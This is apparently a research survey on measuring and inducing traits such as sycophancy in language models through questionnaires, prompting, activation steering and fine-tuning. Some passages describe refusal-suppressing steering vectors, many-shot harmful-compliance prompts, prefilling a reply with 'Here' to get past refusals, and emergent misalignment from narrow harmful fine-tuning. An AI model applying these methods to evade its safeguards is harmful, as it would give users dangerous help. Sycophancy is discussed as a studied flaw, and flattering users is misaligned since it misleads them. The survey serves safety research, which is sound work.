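### When the questionnaire repeats the prompt

Most studies of prompted personality use the Big Five, a standard set of human traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents usually rate how well each statement in a list describes them, from 1 to 5. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) builds its prompts from 104 trait adjectives. The researchers matched these to the five traits and 30 narrower facets of the IPIP-NEO questionnaire, and wrote new adjectives where there were too few. Words such as "a bit" and "extremely" set the level of each trait. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reuses the list, then gives the models the 300-item IPIP-NEO to check that the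 prompts worked.

In this design, the prompt describes the same trait that the questionnaire measures. If a prompt describes the model as extremely talkative, for example, the model can give the expected rating for the statement "is talkative" just by reading the prompt. A higher score is therefore almost no evidence of an internal variable for extraversion.

Even without a trait prompt, models can identify what a typical questionnaire item measures. Song and colleagues showed models each item with a definition of a trait and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The mean F1 was 0.83 on the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), but 0.09 on realistic user questions with replies that human ratings had linked to particular traits and values.

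Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. An item's trait explained 49% of the variation in the models' ratings with the original wording and 24% with the new wording, compared with about 9% expected by chance. For a questionnaire about values, the figure fell only from 53% to 43%. The models still recognised many of the rewritten items, so the full effect of obvious wording may be larger. Consistent answers across a questionnaire are therefore weak evidence of a single underlying variable.

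Overlap also occurs in tests of steering vectors. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tested vectors for extraversion with ten statements, five of which came from the questionnaire they had used to derive the vectors.

### Agreement bias

Some survey respondents tend to agree with any statement. Researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the effect in human surveys. Researchers guard against it with reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. For extraversion, "I talk a lot" would be a forward item and "I keep in the background" a reverse-keyed one. They subtract ratings of reverse-keyed items from 6 to put both kinds of item on the same scale.

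A model that starts to agree more with every statement can seem to have changed its trait. Suppose an extraversion scale has six forward items and two reverse-keyed ones, and a model rates all eight 3 out of 5. An intervention then makes it answer 4 to everything. The forward items now score 4 and the reverse-keyed ones 6 − 4 = 2, so the average is (6 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 8 = 3.5. Extraversion seems to have risen by half a point, although the model now agrees both that it talks a lot and that it keeps in the background. With four items of each kind, the average would have stayed at 3.

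*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) measures the bias directly:

agree bias = mean score on forward items − mean score on reverse-keyed items

where the reverse-keyed scores are the ones after subtraction from 6. A model that always gave the strongest agreement would score 5 − 1 = 4. People average close to zero. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, which was higher than that of 89% of people, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had a bias of 1.5.

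Newer models can have the same problem. Personality in weight space's *Behaviour*, a project page on 134 trait adapters, reports that the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B gave the forward items of the BFI-44 an average rating of 4.64 and the reverse-keyed items 2.88. Reversing the second average gives 6 − 2.88 = 3.12, so the bias is 4.64 − 3.12, or about 1.5.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares 56 models' profiles from forward items alone with their profiles from reverse-keyed items alone. It concludes that the models' answers appear consistent because of response bias, not a latent trait. Leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain negations, such as "I don't talk a lot", barely changed the correlation between the two kinds of item, which suggests that the finding isn't due to models misreading negations.

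The bias is especially hard to separate from the trait when the trait is sycophancy, because a prompt that tells a model to agree with its user may also make it agree with the statements in a questionnaire.

### Self-reports and behaviour

Han and colleagues tested whether prompts that change a model's description of itself also change what it does. They used three prompting strategies to give models an agreeable persona. To measure sycophancy, they had each model answer moral dilemmas, then presented the same dilemmas with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answers.

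The persona strongly affected questionnaire answers but had little or no detectable effect on sycophancy. When self-reported agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the persona was present were at least 36 times as high. For sycophancy, the same difference multiplied the odds by at most 1.4, and in some cases the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Prompts for self-regulation likewise changed the self-reports but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game. Without trait prompts, only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

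Part of this gap may arise because the questionnaires ask about broad traits. An agreeable person isn't necessarily a sycophant, and even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates with a particular act above 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour each task would test, such as how carefully the model intended to play a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the best Big Five correlations on these tasks.

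When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a new conversation, the correlation between self-reported and actual sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' self-reports were fairly stable between the two settings (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). The questionnaire had apparently worked as a prompt. It asked the models to evaluate a way of behaving, and they tended to behave that way while the questionnaire was still in the context. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The conditions differed only in temperature, random seed and system prompt, so there may have been little lasting variation in sycophancy. Giving the models character descriptions made their self-reports more stable, but raised the correlation for sycophancy across conversations only to 0.09.

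Human traits might also be the wrong vocabulary for describing language models. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers formed five stable factors. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Three judge models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample. The human and judge ratings correlated moderately, with a mean of 0.51, but self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, though that estimate is very uncertain with only 25 models.

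On one factor, responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. If that difference is real, a researcher who checked a questionnaire only against a judge model would overestimate its validity. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from a single test with a p-value of 0.04.

Similar gaps appear beyond personality. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) lists studies that compare models' stated values with their decisions, and their stated moral views with their actions. It notes that each study measures the gap in a setting of its own design, which makes the sizes of the gaps hard to compare.

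### Prompting compared with vectors and fine-tuning

Because the size of a prompt's effect depends so much on the test, a fair comparison of methods needs several tests. Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran such a comparison on four models. For emotions, they asked the model to pick its current emotion from a list. They also had it write freely, for instance about an imagined memory, and GPT-4o labelled the emotion in the text. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Few-shot" here means an instruction followed by five statements to express. Preference training is fine-tuning that contrasts a wanted answer with an unwanted one.

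| Method | Target emotion picked from a list | Target emotion in open text | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 100% | 87% | 4.6 |
| Instruction only | 100% | 78% | 4.8 |
| Difference-of-means vector, layers 16 and 17 | 99% | 75% | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 47% | 74% | 4.8 |
| Preference training | 34% | 58% | 4.5 |

The few-shot prompt beat fine-tuning by 53 percentage points on the list but by only 14 in open text. A plain instruction beat fine-tuning by 4 points in open text and the vector by 3. The low list score after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean the emotion was weaker, since the training examples were sentences rewritten in an emotional tone and looked nothing like a multiple-choice question. A strong vector added at every layer overtook the prompts in open text, reaching 92%, but fluency fell to 2.4.

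When a model picks a word from a list, its choice can reflect almost entirely compliance with the prompt. When the model was instructed to express "very little" of an emotion, it still picked that emotion from the list every time, although its open-ended text expressed the emotion only 60% of the time.

For personality, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used three tests:

- **Questionnaire:** the model rates how accurately statements describe it.
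- **Scenarios:** the model responds to a situation, such as losing its keys before a meeting, and GPT-4o scores the trait from 1 to 5.
- **Language:** a classifier trained on human essays estimates the trait from an essay the model writes.

Prompting did best on the questionnaire across the five traits. Its lead narrowed or vanished on the other tests of extraversion, where a vector added at a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt. Both kinds of fine-tuning did well on the extraversion questionnaire but worse on scenarios and language. The scenario result is stronger evidence than the language result, because the essay classifier correctly classified only 61% of the human essays it had not seen.

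Few-shot prompts also produced answers to the extraversion scenarios that almost all scored 5 out of 5. This looks more like a caricature of extraversion than a tendency that varies with the situation. On neuroticism and agreeableness, even strong prompts had little effect on the scenario scores. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that earlier training had made the models calm and agreeable. If so, a prompt's failure to change a score may be better evidence of a standing disposition than its success in changing one.

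### Instructions and in-context examples

An instruction names a trait, while in-context examples show it along with other features, such as their subject, length and vocabulary. If every example of flattery is about a business plan, the model may flatter more but also write more about business. A judge that scores only flattery would miss the change in subject.

The emotion experiments offer weak evidence of such priming. When the instruction was to show "very little" of an emotion, adding five strongly emotional statements raised the emotion's rate in open text from 60% to 77%, about the same as when the instruction asked for intense emotion. The statements seem to have outweighed the words "very little".

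In another task, Llama-3.1-8B filled in missing letters and chose words from a list. Its words were closer in emotional tone to the target after a few-shot prompt than after an instruction alone. This advantage disappeared on the 70B version, so how much a prompt primes vocabulary may depend on the model. The few-shot prompts also included an instruction, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the examples from that of the instruction. A cleaner test would use examples alone and compare them with examples on the same subjects that lack the trait. It would also help interpret proposals that a joint law describes the effects of in-context examples and steering vectors.

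### What prompting does well

A prompt does not change the weights, so removing it restores the original model exactly. Prompted text also usually stays fluent, as the emotion experiments show.

For research on internal variables, the main advantage of prompting is that it produces only states that text can produce, whereas an added vector can put the residual stream in a state that no input would produce. If researchers find an internal state that causes sycophancy under a prompt, they know that the unmodified model can reach that state and use it. But it may not do so in ordinary conversations, where few users tell it to flatter them.

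Prompts that invite a trait without naming it come closer to those conditions. For example, a user who mentions a false belief gives the model an opportunity to be sycophantic without telling it to be.

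## Biases of activation addition

If activation addition makes a model more sycophantic, the model isn't simply following a request to flatter, because its input contains none. But the method can put the model in internal states that no text produces, and very different vectors can have the same effect. A vector also reflects any differences besides the intended trait between the texts used to compute it, such as topic and style.

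### States that no prompt produces

A state that no text produces would reveal little about how the model normally shows a trait. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steered activations almost surely match those of no prompt, where "almost surely" means with probability one. The proof has four steps:

1. Prompts are countable. Each is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could list them all. The states that prompts can produce are therefore a countable set of points in a continuous space.
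2. A transformer with smooth internal functions is real-analytic in its parameters Θ, which means that a Taylor series gives its exact value near every setting of the weights. The squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's ordinary activation is then analytic too:

   g(Θ, v) = |h′ − (h + v)|²

Here h is the activation just before the researcher adds v, and h′ is the activation that the other prompt produces.
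3. If an analytic function isn't zero everywhere, the points where it is zero have measure zero, meaning that they fill no volume. The function g isn't zero everywhere, because when v = 0 it is the distance between two different prompts' activations, which earlier work had shown almost never coincide. For weights and a vector drawn at random from continuous distributions, the probability of a match is therefore zero.
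4. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, and a countable sum of zero probabilities is zero.

A hypothetical model has a single weight θ, and its activation is θ on prompt A and θ² on prompt B. Adding a vector of 1 to the activation on A gives the activation on B only if θ + 1 = θ², so θ must be about 1.618 or −0.618. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling either value. More prompts add more such values, but the probability is still zero because the values remain countable.

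Researchers, however, compute steering vectors from the model's own activations rather than choosing them at random. Mishra and colleagues extend the proof to difference-of-means vectors built from at least two texts on each side. With only one text on each side, v would be h(A) − h(B), and adding it to h(B) would give exactly h(A). They also show that a vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to produce a match at the next.

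They then searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three small models of about a billion parameters or fewer, using one vector that suppresses refusals and another for an "evil" persona. Their search algorithm, SipIt, tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the activation. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but on steered activations it found no match even for the first token. The tokens with the closest activations usually spelled out the original prompt, which led to the unsteered answer.

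SipIt considers only prompts as long as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones. They placed up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But the more examples they added, the further its activations moved from the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues infer that prompting and steering work differently inside the model.

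The growing distance is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a long prefix changes the activations in many ways at once. Suppose the ordinary activation is (0, 0), steering moves it to (0, 3), and the examples move it to (5, 3). The examples reproduce the full steering effect along the second coordinate, but they also change the first coordinate, so the distance to the steered state rises from 3 to 5.

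A version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist attacks on its internal states provides stronger evidence that steering can bypass a model's usual computation. Steering made this version comply with harmful requests 91% of the time, but forcing its reply to begin with the word "Here" never did. On the standard version, steering succeeded 99% of the time and forcing the first word succeeded 93% of the time. However, only one kind of text attack failed, and others might have worked.

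### Whether an exact match matters

The theorem applies to vectors of any size. Adding a random vector a billionth as long as the activation would almost surely give a state that no prompt produces, although it would hardly change the model's answers. Whether a prompt can produce a state exactly therefore can't distinguish a harmless change from one that breaks the model. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round activations to a limited number of digits. Mishra and colleagues got similar experimental results with a model rounded to four bits, but they leave open whether a prompt can come close to a steered state. For research on internal variables, a prompt that comes close enough to have the same effect would be more informative than an exact match.

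Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for such prompts. The experiment began with a vector that makes a model answer in German, built from German and English versions of the same exchanges. Akar added it at the formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the model's reply, and recorded the resulting activations at four layers. A search algorithm then looked for 20 tokens to place after the prompt, so that the unedited model would produce similar activations at the same positions. At each of 250 steps, it tried hundreds of single-token changes and kept the one that minimised

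L(s) = Σ |a(s) − t|²

where a(s) is the activation with suffix s, t is the target activation, and the sum runs over layers and positions.

On Gemma-2-2B, adding the vector produced German answers to 90% of 30 English prompts. Suffixes optimised separately for each prompt to match the vector's activations succeeded on 86.7%. An ordinary suffix search, which aimed at a German opening sentence instead, succeeded on 36.7%. Text could therefore reproduce much of the vector's effect, even though the suffixes did not match its activations exactly.

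Akar also converted the suffixes back into vectors by subtracting the activations without each suffix from those with it. Adding the average of these differences over all 30 prompts as a steering vector made the model answer in German 66.67% of the time at a strength of 1 and 80% at a strength of 2. Vectors from a single suffix, used only on that suffix's own prompt, did worse, with 50% and 63.33% at the same strengths. Averaging may have removed changes specific to one prompt or suffix.

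These results weaken the objection that vectors work only by creating unnatural states, but they come from one model and 30 prompts. Akar tested the averaged vector on the same prompts that had supplied the suffixes, so it could work less well on new prompts. The recovery experiment measured only how often the model answered in German, so it doesn't show whether the recovered vector points the same way as the original. An output language is also easier to specify than a trait such as sycophancy, and Akar found that how well a suffix can imitate a vector depends on the concept.

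### Straight and curved paths

Steered activations can also vary in how closely they resemble the model's normal ones. If the activations for different levels of a trait lie along a curve, adding a vector that points straight from one end to the other moves them off the curve at intermediate strengths. For example, on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre, while the midpoint of the arc is (0.71, 0.71), at a distance of 1.

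In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared curved and straight steering paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations over questions with the same correct answer. The averages for the seven days formed a loop in calendar order. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through them, then replaced the model's activation with successive points along either the curve or a straight line.

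Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. They then averaged the distance from this curve along each path, using

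distance(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

where p and q are two sets of output probabilities. The distance is zero when they are identical.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight paths gave outputs on average 2.8 times as far from natural ones. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The paths they found followed the curve of ordinary activations more closely than straight lines did.

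Days, months, letters and ages have a known order, and questions about them have one right answer. Nobody can list the levels of sycophancy in this way, so it isn't clear whether the activations for sycophancy form a curve. If they do, a single vector would work best for small changes, because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. Adding the vector at high strength could then produce unnatural answers even if the model has an internal variable for the trait.

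### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors have the same effect on behaviour, so a vector's ability to raise sycophancy does not show that its direction is the model's representation of sycophancy.

Their argument concerns the logits, the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For a small push, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the push:

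logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each logit changes with each number in h. Suppose that some vector v₀ has no first-order effect on any logit, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same first-order effect as v. Adding any multiple of v₀ makes no difference either.

For example, suppose the logits depend on only the first two numbers in a three-number residual stream. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 20) then have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is 5/45 = 0.11.

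The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show how many such directions a real model has. J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ is harmless everywhere only if Jv₀ = 0 on every prompt. The approximation also gets worse as α grows. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B matter, but they base this on how much activations vary across 200 prompts, not on J. If each prompt supplied one activation, the estimate could not have exceeded 199, however many dimensions affect the output.

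The experiments cover formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, one vector was a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts, and a second came from the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. Classifiers scored the steered texts for each trait, and the two vectors' average scores always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Another test added random perpendicular vectors to v. With ten such vectors for each trait, the average difference from v alone stayed below 0.2, a common threshold for a negligible effect.

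These small differences would be good evidence for non-uniqueness if both vectors had changed the trait, but two vectors that do nothing also give equal scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably change behaviour, but they do not tabulate trait scores with v against scores without steering. This omission matters for the case they consider most striking, sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but their trait scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If one vector had made the text clearly more positive, we would expect a vector pointing partly the opposite way to make it more negative. We would see a small difference if neither vector had much effect on sentiment at that strength.

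The test with perpendicular vectors has a similar weakness. The random vectors had a length of one, but the formula for v does not scale v to length one. If v were ten units long, adding one unit at right angles would produce a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.995 to v, so similar results would be unsurprising.

A separate comparison added either v or a perpendicular vector of the same length and measured the logits directly. Adding v changed the logits, though this doesn't show that it affected the trait. Adding a perpendicular vector changed them 85% to 105% as much as v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. If Jv₀ = 0 explained the equal trait scores, the perpendicular vectors should have left the logits almost unchanged. The classifiers may have missed large changes in the text that had little to do with the trait.

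*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides better evidence that the steering vector for a behaviour is not unique. Braun derived vectors from seven kinds of prompt, and some pairs had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet all seven kinds raised the target behaviours on average compared with no steering.

### Why one variable allows many vectors

Suppose that a model does have an internal variable z for sycophancy, and computes it as a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream:

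z = w · h

Adding αv to h changes z by α(w · v). If w is (1, 0, 0) and α is 1, the vectors (2, 5, 0) and (2, 0, −9) both raise z by 2, though their cosine similarity is only 0.08. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the vectors that raise z by a given amount form a 4,095-dimensional set. So if there is a single variable, we should expect many different vectors to work.

Because steering vectors are not unique, a vector's success doesn't show that it is the direction the model uses. If the model reads a variable z along a direction w, adding a different vector v can succeed as long as v has some component along w. Similarly, a low cosine between two vectors doesn't show that they act through different variables. To test whether they do, researchers would have to estimate w and hold z fixed while adding each vector.

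The parts of v that don't affect z may still change other things, such as the model's warmth or the length of its answers.

### What else the vector contains

A vector can pick up unintended differences between the examples used to build it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a case from image generation, in which an age vector was built from pairs of captions, such as one about a young woman and one about an old man. The vector changed the gender of the people in the images along with their age. The remedy was to balance the pairs so that both genders appeared equally often at both ages.

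In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a confound to measure how much damage it does in language models. They sorted the training examples for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, into five groups by topic. They then built vectors from two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single group. Each vector was the difference between the average activation for one concept and the average over all concepts.

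With the skewed data, the steering score fell 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The score combines how well the text expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The cosine between the vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, so about 72% (0.849²) of the vector's squared length lay along that direction.

If researchers know the direction u of a confound and scale it to length one, they can remove it by projection:

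v′ = v − (u · v)u

Doing this restored the score to 0.583. Because the confound is usually unlabelled, Xenos and colleagues propose a method that uses examples of several other concepts. It keeps the directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than the other concepts' do, and discards the rest of the vector. Without topic labels, it scored 0.543 on the skewed data, and the vector's cosine with the topic fell to 0.071.

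For sycophancy, this kind of cleaning requires judging what belongs to the trait. Flattering answers tend to be warm, so if warmth is among the other concepts, the method may remove either a style that accompanied the flattery or part of the flattery itself. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead splits the differences between activations into candidate directions using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a small number of parts. Researchers then steer with each direction to find out what it does.

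### Vectors that favour an answer

When a questionnaire has fixed answers, a vector may contain a preference for one of them. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) reports an extreme case in Llama-3.2-1B. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it, and it always replied that the statement followed.

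Yuan and Vlachos built a vector by subtracting the mean activation on failures from the mean on successes. Adding it biased the model toward reporting contradictions. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% when they added the vector only to the questions about contradictions, but fell from 99.6% to 40.4% when they added it to questions that the model already answered correctly, because the model now reported contradictions where there were none.

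This happened because of how they built the vector. A success on a contradiction almost always meant answering "contradiction", and a failure meant giving the other answer, so the difference between successes and failures was mostly a difference between two words. Yuan and Vlachos got the same behaviour on other reasoning tasks by raising the logit of the word directly. A vector built from the first principal component instead of the difference of means had the same flaw and reduced accuracy on the easy questions to 44.2%.

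They added the vector at layer 13 of 16. With so few layers left before the model converts the residual stream into logits, a vector can raise the logit of one word almost regardless of the question. Adding the vector at earlier layers had weak effects that weren't specific to contradictions, so it did not reveal a genuine repair either.

A sycophancy vector built from two-option questions could have the same fault. If the agreeing answer is more often A than B, the vector will partly encode a preference for A. Balancing the letters removes that problem but not agreement bias, a general tendency to say yes. Researchers could test for this bias by adding the vector while the model answers yes-or-no questions that it already answers well and in which no user gives an opinion. If the model starts to answer yes to "Is Paris the capital of Italy?", the vector has changed more than its deference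 to users.

### What predicts reliable steering

A vector that raises the average score can still lower the scores on many individual questions. Braun tested difference-of-means vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Adding the vectors moved about a third of all answers away from the target behaviour, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

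Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer reliably. The first was how closely the activation differences agreed in direction. For each pair of contrasting texts, Braun subtracted one activation from the other, then took the cosine between this difference and the final vector, which is the average of all the differences. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with that average. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the average describes neither well. Datasets with higher average cosines had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

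The other property was separability. Braun projected the activations of both sets of texts onto the steering direction and measured the distance between the two groups relative to their spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋) / 2)

If two groups have means of 1 and −1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Higher d′ values predicted more reliable steering.

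Activation differences may agree closely because the trait has a single direction, but a shared confound would also make them agree. If every sycophantic example begins with the same instruction, the differences will agree partly because of that instruction. Braun's comparison of prompt types suggests that this happens. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training texts made the differences agree more closely, but the resulting vectors did not steer clearly better than those from plain questions with an answer attached. The *Persona Vectors* recipe also relies on opposed instructions, so close agreement among its differences is weak evidence that they have isolated a trait.

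Some mixing of concepts may be unavoidable. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some concept directions must overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between two activations as a weighted sum of these overlapping directions. Different combinations can add up to the same difference, so the difference alone doesn't determine how much of each concept it contains.

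Gao and colleagues tested this account on 100 concepts, such as topics that a text should mention. For pairs of prompts with the same target concept, they checked whether the concept appeared at similar steering strengths when the activation differences were similar. The correlation was close to zero (−0.034). Braun predicted average reliability for whole datasets, whereas Gao and colleagues tried to predict what would happen on single prompts, so the results don't contradict each other. Together, they suggest that researchers can estimate whether a vector will work on average but not which answers it will change.

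### Controls for a steering experiment

The simplest control for a steering vector is a set of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and token positions. Researchers need many of them, since a single one might raise or lower the trait score by chance. They also need the score without steering.

If v and a perpendicular vector have equal length, their sum is 1.41 times as long as v. Adding the whole sum therefore gives the model a larger push than adding v alone, but shrinking the sum to the length of v keeps only 71% of the original push along v. Reporting both versions would show whether length or direction explains a difference. Activations also differ in length between tokens, so Xenos and colleagues scale the added vector to the activation at each token.

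Researchers also need a minimum standard of coherence. In their work on emotions and personality, Xenos and colleagues count a vector's effect only at strengths where fluency and relevance to the prompt both exceed 85%. AxBench combines its three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one of them is low. People can also check these ratings. In one of these studies, 23 raters judged 296 texts and ranked the methods in the same order as the judge model.

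For each prompt, Gao and colleagues split the steering vector into a part along that prompt's own activation difference and a part perpendicular to it. When they kept more of the perpendicular part, the target concept appeared at lower strengths, but so did incoherent text. A vector that raises the trait score at a low strength may therefore be less pure than one that needs a higher strength. Scores at a single strength would not show this, so researchers should plot both the trait score and coherence over a range of strengths.

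Finally, researchers should tune the controls as much as they tune the vector itself. If they try ten strengths for v and report the best one, they should do the same for each random vector. As with the layer, they should choose the strength on one set of questions and report the results on another.

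## Biases of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning rewards only the text of a model's answers, so it can make flattery more probable either by increasing a variable the model already had or by creating a new mechanism that produces the same words. In either case, the flattery looks more like a disposition than a prompted model's does, because it occurs without an instruction or any edits to the model's activations while it runs.

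### Revealing a trait or creating one

Suppose a toy model has a variable z that raises both praise and agreement:

praise = z + b₁

agreement = z + b₂

Researchers train the model on examples of praise until its praise score rises by 2. Agreement also rises by 2 if training raised z by 2, but stays the same if training raised b₁ instead. Both changes fit the training examples equally well, so researchers can distinguish them only by testing behaviour that the examples didn't show. Even this test can mislead, because training can create a new route that affects several behaviours. For example, a learned preference for warm wording might increase both praise and agreement.

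The same ambiguity arises in research on capabilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as raising the probability of behaviours a model can already reach, and creation as expanding the set of behaviours it can reach. Either can result from training on examples or from reinforcement learning, so the type of training doesn't show which one occurred.

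The amount of data needed is a better clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from its training data with

EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions. EDL adds up how far the loss on each example exceeds the final loss. If the losses on four successive examples are 5, 3, 1 and 1 bits and the final loss is 1, the EDL is 4 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 6 bits. A model that has to learn many separate facts would have high losses for longer, so its EDL would be higher. A model that already has eight possible ways of answering may need only one example to identify the right one.

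Experiments fit this account. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions were enough to recover much of the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-parameter model, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of a performance gap.

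This evidence is less useful for traits. Any chat model can already flatter on request, so a few examples should be enough whether training raises a variable for sycophancy or adds a new trigger for the existing ability. Donoway and colleagues warn that models learn an output format quickly, which can look like learning an ability. For example, a model that starts every answer with "Great question!" after ten examples may have learned only that opening.

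### Predicting the change before training

If fine-tuning reveals something already in the model, measurements taken before fine-tuning should help predict its effects. The most detailed tests of this concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded the original model's activation h on each of 822 chat prompts, and its average activation m over the prompts in the harmful training data. They then calculated

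distance = 1 − cos(h, m)

A judge model scored how evil the trained models' answers to the 822 prompts were. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before training.

Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. They reported results from the best layer for each model, although many other layers showed the same trend. In three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly.

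If training raised a variable equally on every prompt, it would not produce this decline with distance. The change seems to depend on how the original model represents the training prompts. Training could still act through a variable for misalignment, but it would have to raise that variable more on some prompts than on others.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before training to predict how harmless its answers to individual questions would be after training. Their predictors explained 20% to 50% of the variation. However, they had to fit the predictors to scores from after training, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made before training.

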